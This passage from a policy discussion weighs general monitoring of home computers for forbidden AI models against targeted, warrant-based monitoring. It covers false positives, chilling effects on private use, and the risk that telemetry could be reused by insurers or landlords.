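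Supporters of scanning can also point to results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, says that matching known images works, is already in use and protects privacy. In the EU talks, Spain cited a Spanish organisation that had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok.

Almost everyone monitored would be doing nothing wrong. If one home computer in 10,000 were running a forbidden model, a general monitor would also watch the other 9,999 and wrongly flag some of them. Many people run a model at home because they don't want a company to see their medical questions, legal problems or private writing. Some of them would stop using it for these things if they knew a monitor was present, even one that couldn't read what they typed.

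Targeted monitoring avoids much of this loss of privacy. Investigators with a warrant for one computer intrude on one household, and they can use the more precise file and memory methods. Employers can limit monitoring to laptops they own and tell staff what the software records. Neither approach would find someone nobody suspects, which is the main argument for a general monitor.

A general monitor could also reveal other activity. Kim and colleagues used graphics-card timing to identify both neural networks and which of 200 websites a person was loading. Telemetry collected to detect training could interest an insurer, a landlord or a divorce lawyer, because it shows who was at home and awake. A law can forbid such uses, but legislators can later change it. If the device deletes its readings after a few seconds, there is no archive for anyone to demand, though a software update could stop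 the deletion.
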